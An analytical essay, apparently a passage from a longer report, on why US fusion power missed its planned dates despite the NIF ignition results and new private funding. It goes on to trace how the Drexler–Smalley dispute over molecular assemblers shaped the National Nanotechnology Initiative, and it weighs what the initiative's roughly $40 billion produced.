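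Laser researchers had asked for such a machine since the mid-1980s, but defense officials had turned them down. Weapons designers preferred to spend the money on underground tests. Then in 1992 the United States stopped underground testing. According to Conn, the designers now needed other ways to check that aging weapons would still work, and they began to support the laser. By 1999 the government was spending more than $500 million a year on this kind of fusion, over twice what the magnetic program received. The magnetic program's scientific results were at least as good, but it had no backer with an urgent use for them.

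The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, years late, at a cost of about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the original estimate. A campaign to reach ignition by 2012 failed. Livermore physicists had relied on computer simulations that overestimated how evenly the capsule would implode, and they spent another decade finding and correcting the flaws.

On December 5, 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. They took almost eight months to repeat this. Results then improved quickly, and in April 2025 a shot produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of about 4.

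This showed that fusion fuel can be ignited in a laboratory, which had long been in doubt, but it is much weaker evidence that a fusion power plant is feasible. The laser draws around 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and even the April 2025 shot returned less than 3 percent of that. A plant would have to fire several times a second with cheap, identical targets, while this laser fires about once a day. More efficient lasers exist, but the weapons program didn't need one.

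### Would more money have met the deadline?

A chart that fusion supporters often share online compares the budgets in the 1976 plan with what Congress spent. From the mid-1980s, actual spending was below even the budget that the planners thought might never produce a reactor. People usually conclude from the chart that fusion is late because it was underfunded.

The fusion program received much less money than its plans called for. Rowberg's figures for fiscal 1978 to 1998 add up to about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars. That is 29 percent of the $15.5 billion needed for Logic III, the schedule with a demonstration plant in 1998. The program received 42 percent of a lower estimate from 1979, which was $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars for a plant in 2000. The United States built only the first machine in the plan. Rowberg allows that with full funding a demonstration plant might possibly have been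 running on time.

The materials facility in Richland is the best evidence for this view, because a shortage of money stopped a specific job there that engineers knew how to do. In 2026 fusion companies still named materials that can withstand neutrons among their main long-term problems.

But the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor received its funding and still missed its goal. In 1983 the department expected it to reach breakeven in 1986. The reactor first ran on a full mixture of deuterium and tritium in December 1993, and its best Q was about 0.3. No tokamak reached a Q much above 0.6 in the twentieth century.

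The reason was something the 1976 planners had worried about but could not have known. In the early 1980s physicists found that a tokamak holds its heat less well the harder they heat it. The confinement time τ falls roughly with the square root of the heating power P. The heat in the plasma, which is proportional to nT, equals Pτ, so it rises only with the square root of P. The two effects cancel in the triple product:

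nTτ ∝ √P × (1/√P) = constant.

Beyond a certain point, extra heating raised the temperature without bringing the plasma closer to ignition. In 1982 a German team came across a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time, and ITER depends on it. Even so, a reactor had to be much larger than the planners had hoped. A bigger budget might have led to these discoveries sooner, but it could also have paid for an engineering device too small to work.

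A second problem with the underfunding argument is that the 1976 cost estimates may have been far too low. Logic III would have cost very roughly $70 billion in today's money for several machines, ending with a power plant. Europe now expects to spend well over a third of that on its share of one machine that will produce no electricity. The National Ignition Facility had a committed patron but still cost three times the estimate and reached its goal ten years late. If the 1976 estimates were wrong by a similar factor, Congress could have paid the full $15.5 billion and still had no plant.

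By the late 1990s Europe and Japan each had large tokamaks and, by Rowberg's account, considerably bigger fusion programs than the United States, but they had no power plant either. This counts against blaming the US Congress in particular. It does not refute the broader argument about funding, since neither Europe nor Japan spent at the rate of Logic III.

Fuel is another obstacle. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. The world's civilian supply is a few tens of kilograms, most of it a by-product of Canadian-designed fission reactors, and half of any stock decays within about 12 years. A fusion plant would therefore have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make a new tritium nucleus if it hits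 lithium. Some neutrons are always lost, so the blanket also needs a material such as lead or beryllium, which can give off two neutrons when it absorbs one. In 1985 the department's planners wrote that this research would be complete only when engineers had tested whole blankets in a nuclear environment, which nobody has done yet.

The lack of money was enough to rule out a plant by 2000, since the program received only 29 percent of the estimated cost. Full funding would probably have produced something like ITER a decade or two earlier, along with much better data on materials and blankets. But a working plant by 2000 also depended on the physics being as favorable as the planners hoped, and it turned out to be harder. The two causes were also connected. Once officials were talking about 40 to 50 years, Congress had a good reason to spend less per year, and spending less pushed the date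 back further.

### Private money and another date

Since about 2020, most of the new money has come from investors. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years their trade association has tracked funding, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). They have raised $14.24 billion in total, including $980.7 million from public sources, according to SolarQuarter (2026). Congress appropriated $9.0 billion for magnetic fusion between 1951 and 2000, or very roughly $29 billion in today's money.

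Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised the most money, including $863 million in August 2025 and $1 billion in July 2026. Its tokamak, SPARC, uses a newer kind of superconductor that allows much stronger magnets. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic meter rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power, and a much smaller machine can match a large one's output. Early in 2026 the company was installing SPARC's magnets in Massachusetts and planned to start it in 2027. Helion, which has promised electricity to Microsoft by 2028, reported in February 2026 that its seventh prototype had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. That is hot enough, but temperature is only one of Lawson's three quantities. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reported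 that another company, General Fusion, has a machine named after Lawson and hopes to complete the machine's program in 2028.

As of June 2026, no company had shown that it could generate energy on a commercial scale (Stanciuc, 2026, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*). Still, 71 percent of the 56 companies in the trade association's 2026 survey expected a fusion plant to supply a grid by the 2030s. Physics World described this as growing confidence, but more than two-thirds of 35 companies had given much the same answer in 2021. The companies also have a reason to give early dates, because they need to raise money and few investors would back a date of 2060.

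China relies more on the state. Its companies had received about $5.14 billion by late 2025, second only to those in the United States, under a top-down government strategy, according to Nuclear News' *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025). That count covers eight companies, while the trade association lists four, so the ranking depends on what counts as a company. The next big Chinese tokamak, BEST, is under construction in Hefei and due for completion in 2027. Like SPARC, it is meant to pass Q = 1. If either does, it will be the first magnetic machine to reach the goal Princeton's tokamak missed.

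On June 9, 2026, the US government again set a date for fusion power. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* announced a national strategy for pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. More than 800 scientists and engineers contributed to the strategy, and a new Office of Fusion will carry it out. Companies are to build the plants, while the department is to pay for shared facilities for the remaining work on materials and technology, including the kind it abandoned at Richland. The department said that its part depends on future appropriations and that it was not committing to any level of funding. *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) noted that the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million.

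## How did the case for molecular machines lead to a nanotechnology program that left them out?

Fusion research kept a power plant as its long-term goal through decades of budget cuts, but the national nanotechnology program never included its field's most ambitious goal, machines that build products by positioning molecules. Advocates of these machines had done much to popularize the word "nanotechnology", but the scientists and officials who designed the program built it around other work.

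### Feynman's argument

Richard Feynman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), spoke to the American Physical Society on December 29, 1959. In the published talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he distinguished what physics allows from how anyone might do it. He said he was describing "what could be done if the laws are what we think".

Feynman first considered how small writing could be. To fit all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin, a printer would have to shrink the pages 25,000-fold in each direction. A dot in a printed picture would then be 32 atoms across and cover about 1,000 atoms, enough to keep its shape, and the electron microscopes of the day could read the result. Storing the text as a code would take even less room. Feynman estimated that the world's 24 million books held 10¹⁵ bits of information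 and allowed 100 atoms for each bit. The resulting 10¹⁷ atoms would form a cube about an eighth of a millimeter wide.

Feynman also suggested how to make small machines. An operator would control a set of mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, use them to build hands a quarter of that size, and so on. After six rounds, the hands would be about 4,000 times smaller than normal. If each set built ten of the next size down, the sixth round would produce a million sets. He warned that the parts would stick together, because at that scale the attraction between molecules matters more than gravity.

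Finally he asked whether people could one day place single atoms where they wanted them. As far as he could see, the principles of physics did not forbid it, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. He argued carefully that this was possible and claimed very little beyond that. He asked what use tiny machines would be and answered "Who knows?", and he guessed that by the time physicists could build any molecule, chemists would have found their own way to do it.

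It is unclear how much Feynman's talk influenced later research. Toumey (2008) examines the question at length in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*. McCray (2005) points out in *Will Small be Beautiful* that Feynman never did research of this kind himself. Later advocates quoted him constantly, partly because he had won a Nobel Prize for other work.

### Proteins as existing machines

Eric Drexler, then at a space laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed starting from the other end. Feynman's shrinking tools would still handle atoms in bulk, so irregularities would matter more as the parts got smaller. Living cells already build upward from single molecules. In *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), he set out a route with three steps:

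1. Chemists learn to design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. Engineers combine these proteins into machines that can hold and position other molecules.
3. Those machines build a second generation out of stiffer materials, which can work without water and at extreme temperatures.

The second step had the best evidence, because cells contain such machines. Bacteria swim by turning a rotary motor. A cell's ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions. Each ribosome contains more than 50 proteins, which can assemble themselves in a test tube.

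An obvious objection to the first step was that chemists could not design a protein if they could not predict how a natural one would fold. Drexler replied that design is the easier problem. A protein of 1,000 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Evolution had selected natural proteins for folding reliably, regardless of whether a chemist could predict their shapes.

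He was right about this. By 1988 chemists had designed a protein from scratch that was considerably more stable than natural proteins of its size, even though no one had solved the general problem of predicting how proteins fold.

The third step was the weakest. Cells do not build rigid machines that work in a vacuum, so biology offers no example to copy. Drexler argued that nature is limited to what can evolve in small steps, which is why animals have bones and not graphite composites. He added that anyone who called the route infeasible would seem to need "some general principle precluding success". The absence of such a principle supports the claim that these machines are possible, but it is much weaker evidence that they can feasibly be built, since a project can also fail through a long series of ordinary difficulties.

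### Designs that nobody could build

Drexler took the idea to the public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. The book's central machine was the assembler, which would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Some assemblers would also build copies of themselves, which would make their products very cheap. Drexler also warned that copies that escaped control might consume the living world and turn it into "gray goo". The institute, which he co-founded to promote the technology, has since acknowledged that this scenario kept many scientists from taking the proposal seriously.

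*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) presented the technical case six years later. Drexler calculated how molecular machines would vibrate, lose energy, make errors and suffer radiation damage. He also designed bearings, gears, a mechanical computer and a manufacturing system. Further analysis had persuaded him that swarms of self-copying assemblers would be inefficient, and he now favored desktop-sized factories. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that later investigated the idea, his figures included positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers, at more than a million operations per second.

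Heat is one reason to doubt such precision, because it makes every part vibrate. For a tool held in place with stiffness s at temperature T, the typical displacement is

σ = √(k_B T / s),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, σ is about 0.02 nanometers. Neighboring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometers apart. Suppose, as a simplification, that the tool hits the wrong atom whenever it strays by more than half that distance. This would happen roughly once in 10,000 attempts. Making the support four times as stiff halves the displacement, and the error rate drops to less than one in a trillion. This is why Drexler wanted to build with materials like diamond, which are much stiffer than proteins.

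Drexler called his method theoretical applied science, or exploratory engineering. He wanted to know whether at least one design would work if someone had the tools to make it, whereas an ordinary engineer looks for the best design that a factory can make with its present tools. He could accept a slow or bulky machine in exchange for large safety margins, because he had no customer to satisfy and a poor design that worked would still show that the technology was possible. *Theoretical Applied Science*, a defense of the method, describes its purpose as determining "what can possibly be built, and what can't".

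The method can give good reasons to believe that a machine is possible, but little indication of when it could be built or what it would cost. Designers who use it also have no prototype whose failure would show them their mistakes. A safety margin covers known sources of error but may not cover a chemical reaction that the designer overlooked. The physicist Richard Jones was a critic who expected machines closer to biology to be more practical. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he concluded that *Nanosystems* contained no obvious errors and did not obviously break any physical law, but he still saw serious difficulties in putting its proposals into practice.

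### New microscopes and new forms of carbon

While Drexler worked on designs, other researchers were learning to see and move atoms. In 1981 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM in Zurich, invented the scanning tunneling microscope, for which they shared the Nobel Prize in 1986. The microscope holds a sharp tip just above a conducting surface, and electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunneling. The current falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometers the gap widens, so the microscope can trace the bumps made by single atoms.

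In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, also at IBM, reported that they had used such a tip to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out the company's name. This showed that people could put individual atoms where they wanted them. But xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the atoms only rested on a surface cooled almost to absolute zero. Drexler's machines would have to form strong bonds in three dimensions, repeatedly and reliably.

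In 1985 Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, and his colleagues discovered the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. Smalley shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1996. Japanese scientists described carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, in 1991. Both form by themselves when hot carbon vapor cools under the right conditions, which makes them poor examples of deliberate control over atoms. Advocates of nanotechnology nevertheless presented them as clear examples of it, according to McCray. But researchers could measure them, modify them and write grant proposals about them, which nobody could do with an assembler.

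By June 1992 many scientists were hostile to Drexler's ideas, and one critic called the movement "nanoreligion". Politicians still listened to him. That month he told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore that controlling matter molecule by molecule could become the basis of cleaner and more efficient manufacturing.

### How Roco built the program

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, joined the National Science Foundation in 1990 and started a small program on making nanoparticles. Roco recalls in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2007) that the field first had to overcome a reputation for limited relevance and "pseudoscientific" claims. In November 1996 he brought together a few researchers and officials to work out what a larger program might do, although they had little hope of new money. They studied laboratories abroad, and in the fall of 1998 the White House made them an official working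 group.

The group's 1999 workshop report, *Nanotechnology Research Directions*, covered the state of the science and where it might go. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) credits this report and the survey of foreign laboratories with justifying a national initiative. By Roco's count, more than 150 experts from universities, industry and government helped set the research directions.

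On March 11, 1999, Roco had ten minutes at the White House to propose spending half a billion dollars on nanotechnology in fiscal 2001. The discussion lasted about two hours. More than two dozen other topics were competing for priority, and few experts gave the field much chance.

One of the main arguments was that the United States was falling behind Japan and Europe. Roco's own later figures give this little support. Spending was almost level in 1997, at $116 million in the United States, $120 million in Japan and $126 million in Western Europe. In 1998 the United States spent $190 million, more than either. The stronger complaint was that American work was scattered across a dozen agencies. A participant in the 1997 workshop told McCray that some scientists were uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided in advance that the American effort was too small.

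Smalley was probably the most persuasive witness when a House subcommittee discussed nanotechnology on June 22, 1999. He was being treated for cancer, and he spoke of the medical advances that nanoscale research might bring. He also called the research "intrinsically small science", meaning that the money would go to many individual researchers across the country rather than to one giant machine. Congress had cut fusion funding three years earlier partly because researchers wanted two such machines.

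Roco wrote that by working from the bottom up, the organizers persuaded scientists to support redirecting funds to the new area, while a plan imposed from above might have divided them. This approach helps to explain why the program left out molecular manufacturing. Hardly any laboratory worked on it, so a program built from the interests of existing laboratories was unlikely to include it.

Drexler believes that the program's organizers excluded molecular machines deliberately. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he wrote that they invited no speaker and spent "not one dime" that might suggest the idea deserved consideration. He thought they feared that the public would expect miracles and would associate their particles and coatings with gray goo. Drexler was a party to the dispute, and the official plans went a little further than he implied. They included materials correct down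 to the single atom and, some time after 2006, measurements to guide "the development of nanomachines", but no general-purpose system for building things from molecules.

The organizers kept some of the imagery. Their brochure for the public was subtitled *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. In 1998, Neal Lane, soon to become President Clinton's science adviser, had told Congress about manufactured objects that would repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

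### What Clinton promised

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech on January 21, 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could detect a tumor only a few cells across. He said that some of these goals would take "20 or more years" and that the government therefore had to pay for the research.

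None of them needed an assembler. The library was also a modest goal by Feynman's standards, since a sugar cube one centimeter wide has about half a million times the volume of the speck into which he had calculated that all the world's books could fit.

Clinton gave a minimum timescale but no deadline, and he did not say which goals would take that long. Nobody could therefore hold the nanotechnology program to account in the way they could the fusion program. The 1980 fusion act had named a machine and a year, so anyone could see when that program missed its target.

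In April, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the gray goo scenario in a long warning in the magazine Wired. He singled out self-copying assemblers as a threat to humanity and wanted research to stop. McCray found no direct evidence that the article influenced the debate in Congress, which funded the initiative that fall. But the article gave the program's leaders another reason to keep their distance from Drexler.

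### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The scientific argument became public after funding had begun. In September 2001, Scientific American published Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* alongside an article by Smalley, who argued that assemblers would never work.

Smalley first argued that a single assembler would be too slow. Even if it placed a billion atoms every second, it would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ of them, which is only 12 grams of carbon. Assemblers could make useful amounts only if they made enormous numbers of copies of themselves. He then gave two reasons why assemblers could not do the chemistry.

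When a bond forms, the atoms around it shift too, so Smalley thought an assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, each with its own manipulator, or finger. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and they would not all fit in a space about a nanometer across. This was the "fat fingers" problem. His other objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and would not come off in the right place.

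Drexler replied in open letters in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, holds molecules in a pocket of the right shape, brings the reacting parts together and releases the product, all without gripping each atom separately. A molecular machine could likewise carry one reactive group on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot, where existing bonds would already hold the neighboring atoms. Sticking would be useful if the group bonded more strongly to the product than to the tool. Drexler called this positional control. The machine selects a reaction by where it puts the molecules, while ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions in a liquid.

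Chemical & Engineering News published the final exchange on December 1, 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes don't need fingers, but he asked what kind of enzyme Drexler had in mind. He argued that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley thought this gave up the only working example. He wrote that nobody could do precise chemistry "simply by mushing two molecular objects together". Smalley had earlier credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but he now accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children" (quoted in Piper, 2013, *Nanotech's Troubled Past*).

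Smalley did not show that the reactions in *Nanosystems* would fail, and he offered no calculation for any of them. His general claim was also too strong, since Roco himself wrote that by 2002 researchers had "assembled molecules by physically positioning the component atoms". Smalley was also attacking a machine that could make almost anything, while Drexler was by then defending a factory that could make a more limited range of things. That was partly Drexler's fault, because in 1986 he had defined an assembler as a machine that could build "virtually any stable pattern".

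Drexler cited enzymes to defend a machine that would not work like an enzyme. Enzymes are good evidence for the first two steps of his 1981 argument, but Smalley's question about water concerned the third step, from soft proteins to rigid machines. Drexler had calculations to support that step but no experiment, and he did not explain in the letters how anyone would make the first rigid tool.

Chemists have since found a way around part of the problem. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) describes how a flat surface can align molecules before they react, which Smalley had thought the fingers would have to do. This is progress toward building chosen structures, but they are mostly flat, and Drexler's factory is still a long way off.

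### The study that Congress ordered

President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act two days after the last letters appeared. Clinton had announced the initiative almost four years earlier, and its first fiscal year began in October 2000, before Bush was elected. People sometimes credit Bush with founding it in 2003 because of this law. He increased its budget, and the act gave it a basis in law and authorized $3.7 billion over four years. The act only authorized this money, and it covered nanoscale research in general, although Piper describes Congress as having allotted the whole sum to "advanced chemistry" after choosing between the two men's visions.

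Congress made one decision that bore directly on the dispute when it changed the subject of a planned study. The House bill, which passed 405 to 19, provided for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, what stood in its way and how long it might take. The final act provided for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead.

The two phrases sound alike but describe different processes. In self-assembly, molecules drift in a liquid until matching surfaces meet and stick, as the parts of a ribosome do. In molecular manufacturing, a machine puts the molecules in place. Drexler's 1981 proposal relied on self-assembly to produce the first protein machines, and Smalley did not dispute it. The new wording therefore covered a process both men accepted and left out the one they disagreed about.

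The National Research Council, which does studies for the National Academies, looked at both anyway. Its committee invited advocates to make their case, and that February Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology presented an early version of *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005). The committee also examined the calculations in *Nanosystems*.

In its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, the committee concluded that self-assembly could produce simple materials and devices but was unlikely to be enough for complex ones, because errors add up. If each part has a 99.9 percent chance of joining correctly, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 parts, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Drexler had proposed in 1981 to correct such errors, as cells do when they copy DNA.

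The committee found that scientists could calculate the speed, error rates and energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems in theory but could not predict them with confidence. No one could say which line of research would lead to such systems. The committee recommended basing funding on researchers' ability to produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision".

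Drexler welcomed the committee's report as the first informed judgment in 20 years. Unlike Smalley, the committee did not call the idea impossible. But it did not accept his calculations as evidence of how a real machine would behave, and it asked for the experiments that the field lacked. By the time the committee reported, federal agencies had spent more than $4 billion through the initiative on other kinds of nanotechnology.

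## What did the National Nanotechnology Initiative buy?

From fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2015, US agencies spent about $20.9 billion on research that they reported as nanotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Annual spending peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and then fell to about $1.5 billion. Five agencies accounted for 95 percent of the total: the National Science Foundation ($5.5 billion), the Department of Defense ($4.8 billion), the National Institutes of Health ($4.2 billion), the Department of Energy ($4.0 billion) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ($1.3 billion).

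The 2024 and 2026 figures below come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). All amounts are rounded and in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 (estimate) | 2024 | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 150 | 335 | 429 | 413 | 453 | 131 |
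| National Institutes of Health | 40 | 165 | 457 | 411 | 765 | 459 |
| Energy | 88 | 208 | 374 | 330 | 470 | 368 |
| Defense | 125 | 352 | 440 | 142 | 374 | 394 |
| Standards and Technology | 33 | 79 | 115 | 84 | 53 | 38 |
| Others | 28 | 61 | 99 | 108 | 134 | 59 |
| Total | 464 | 1,200 | 1,913 | 1,488 | 2,248 | 1,449 |

President Biden requested a record $2.2 billion for the initiative for fiscal 2025, according to the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*. For fiscal 2026, President Trump requested about a third less than agencies expected to spend in 2025, including a two-thirds cut at the National Science Foundation. Congress rejected most of his proposed cut to the foundation's total budget, so the foundation's nanotechnology spending in 2026 is probably well above his request.

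The National Science and Technology Council puts the initiative's total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request. The total in 2019 was almost $29 billion, including the 2020 request, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Adding the yearly figures since then brings that to only about $42 billion. The difference is close to the $4.95 billion that a federal biomedical agency received for COVID-19 work from 2020 to 2022. The council leaves this money out of its yearly chart but apparently counts it in its total. Without the pandemic money and the 2026 request, agencies have reported very roughly $40 billion.

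### What the agencies counted

The initiative's budget is only a sum of agency budgets, so its total depends on what each agency chooses to report. The White House budget office guided the agencies with a definition that required structures to be roughly 1 to 100 nanometers in size and to have "novel properties and functions because of their small or intermediate size".

The size limit excludes very little. A typical protein is about 5 nanometers across, and a DNA double helix is 2 nanometers wide. Tire makers had been adding carbon particles within the limit to rubber for most of a century. Transistors shrank below 100 nanometers in the early 2000s, after decades of miniaturization. So many chemists, biologists and chip engineers could qualify without changing their work.

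The requirement for novel properties should have excluded research that merely involved small things. But many materials behave somewhat differently at this scale, and each agency judged its own projects. The definition also covers nanoscale structures inside larger systems, so work on a battery or an aircraft part could count. Drexler's molecular machines would also have fitted the definition, but agencies could meet it without funding them.

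Agencies had counted $270 million of nanotechnology research in fiscal 2000, before the initiative began, which equals 58 percent of the initiative's first-year total. In 2002 some officials on its coordinating committee told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 percent of the $140 million increase for fiscal 2002 was existing research that agencies had reclassified or reallocated. For fiscal 2003 the president requested another $105 million. The officials said that only the increases for the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which totaled $24 million, included new money, so at most 23 percent of the requested growth was new.

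Later totals also depended on what agencies counted. The Defense Department's figure for 2008 included many projects that members of Congress had added outside the initiative's plan. The department's reported spending fell from $426 million in 2012 to $170 million in 2013, but the totals alone do not show how much research stopped. NASA's latest figures include science programs that it had not reported before. According to Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, the National Science Foundation planned to spend about $425 million on new nanotechnology awards in 2021 but counted about $620 million because other programs contributed.

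The initiative may have added roughly $14 billion to agencies' reported spending from 2001 to 2015, before subtracting relabeled research. This estimate assumes that without the initiative, spending would have kept growing at 6 percent a year, its rate from 1999 to 2000, and totaled about $6.7 billion. The initiative could have added much less, because reported spending had more than doubled between 1997 and 1999, before it began.

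### Centers, papers and patents

The clearest result is a set of shared laboratories. The Department of Energy built five nanoscale research centers at its national laboratories, and the National Science Foundation set up 19 university centers. Researchers can use clean rooms, electron microscopes and etching machines that their own universities or companies could not afford. They logged nearly a million hours in fiscal 2022 at the 16 main sites of a network funded by the foundation, and outside users accounted for a quarter of those hours, according to *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

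The initiative probably caused much of this. The foundation had supported a smaller network of shared laboratories since 1994, but five new federal centers would have been hard to justify without a national program. Many nanotechnology facilities now struggle to pay for maintenance and skilled staff, according to the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)*.

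Publications are weaker evidence. Roco found that the number of nanotechnology papers worldwide grew by about 13 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, compared with 3.3 percent for all technology fields. International patent applications grew by 19 percent a year, compared with 3.4 percent. But the US share of the papers fell from 25 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2022 as Chinese output grew, though American authors contributed to about 65 percent of the nanotechnology papers in three of the most prestigious journals in 2022.

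These counts also depend on a loose definition. Roco searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and the most common one among recent American papers was "quantum", even after he separated out quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. The counts may therefore include work by physicists who never thought of it as nanotechnology. The National Research Council's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) warns more generally that a measurement has little value for judging the program unless someone has established how it relates to the desired outcome.

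Estimates of revenue differ even more. Roco puts revenue from products that depend on nanotechnology at about $750 billion in the US and $3 trillion worldwide in 2020. He counts the full price of a device if a nanoscale component makes it competitive, so his totals include most of the semiconductor industry. He gets his estimate of 6 million nanotechnology workers by assuming one worker for every $500,000 of revenue, so it isn't separate evidence. PCAST counted only companies that identify as nanotechnology businesses and found $42 billion of US revenue in 2017. Its count leaves out large companies that use nanotechnology in part of their business. Neither estimate separates out the revenue that would have existed without the initiative.

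### Vaccines, porous crystals and chips

The White House's *PCAST Releases Report Outlining Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) calls the initiative "a driving force behind the development of microelectronics, mRNA vaccines", and new energy technologies. The history of individual products suggests that it played a smaller role.

The main COVID-19 vaccines carry messenger RNA, a molecule with instructions for making a viral protein. RNA breaks down quickly in the body and does not easily enter cells, so manufacturers enclose it in lipid nanoparticles, fatty particles about 100 nanometers across. One of the lipids has almost no electric charge in the blood, which makes the particle less toxic. After a cell takes the particle in, acid gives this lipid a positive charge, which helps the particle break through the membrane around it and release the RNA.

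British scientists had described simpler fatty capsules in the 1960s, and US regulators approved a cancer drug in such a capsule in 1995. Much of the work on the newer particles took place in Vancouver, where Pieter Cullis and his colleagues developed lipids that change their charge. A drug using such lipids reached the US market in 2018, and a Vancouver company supplied the lipid technology for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The National Institutes of Health paid for important research on messenger RNA, and some American work on nanoparticles also helped. But it is hard to argue that the vaccines depended on a US initiative when the particles had such a long history outside it. The billions in pandemic funding are even weaker evidence, since the government would have spent that money on vaccines whether or not they counted as nanotechnology.

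Metal-organic frameworks are crystals in which organic molecules link metal ions and leave tiny pores between them. A few grams can have an internal surface as large as a soccer field, so they can absorb a lot of gas or water. The American chemist Omar Yaghi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing them. The National Science and Technology Council notes that the National Science Foundation and the departments of Energy and Defense helped fund his work.

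Chemists had discovered these materials in the late 1980s, however, and Yaghi published one of his best-known frameworks in 1999. Chemists in Calgary, Canada, developed CALF-20, a framework now sold for capturing carbon dioxide. Federal grants mattered to Yaghi's research, but his success before 2001 suggests that agencies might well have supported it without the Initiative.

Computer chips account for far more revenue than either. By Roco's estimate, chips with features smaller than 100 nanometers brought in about $350 billion in 2020, or 80 to 90 percent of all semiconductor revenue. Chipmakers had planned to make features that small before the initiative began. Public research did help them shrink chips further. In the late 1990s DARPA funded a group at Berkeley that developed a transistor with a raised fin, which leaks less current when it is off, and chipmakers adopted fin-shaped transistors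 from about 2012. But this project also came before the initiative.

In all three cases, agencies that later joined the initiative paid for useful research, and the initiative probably changed the timing or the amount more than the outcome. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* similarly says that it is hard to separate advances due to the initiative from those that would have happened without it. It more confidently credits the initiative with drawing attention to the field, building laboratories and getting agencies to cooperate.

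### Roco's verdict and Drexler's

Roco says the program succeeded by the goals it set. He proposed it and helped run it, so he has a stake in that judgment, but his case is fairly strong. The organizers wanted physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers to share methods for controlling matter at the nanoscale, and many now do. Since 2014, about 14 percent of the National Science Foundation's new awards have involved nanotechnology. Roco also credits the initiative with starting new fields in the United States and prompting research programs in other countries.

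Roco acknowledges several shortfalls. Scientists still lacked general methods for designing materials to order, universities did not get the large manufacturing facilities he wanted, and quantum computing progressed more slowly than he had expected in 2000. Public awareness of nanotechnology stayed at about 30 percent despite years of outreach. Some of the successes he lists are less impressive than they sound. For example, one goal he counts as met was for federal spending to grow by about 20 percent a year in the first decade, which measures the program's cost rather than its results.

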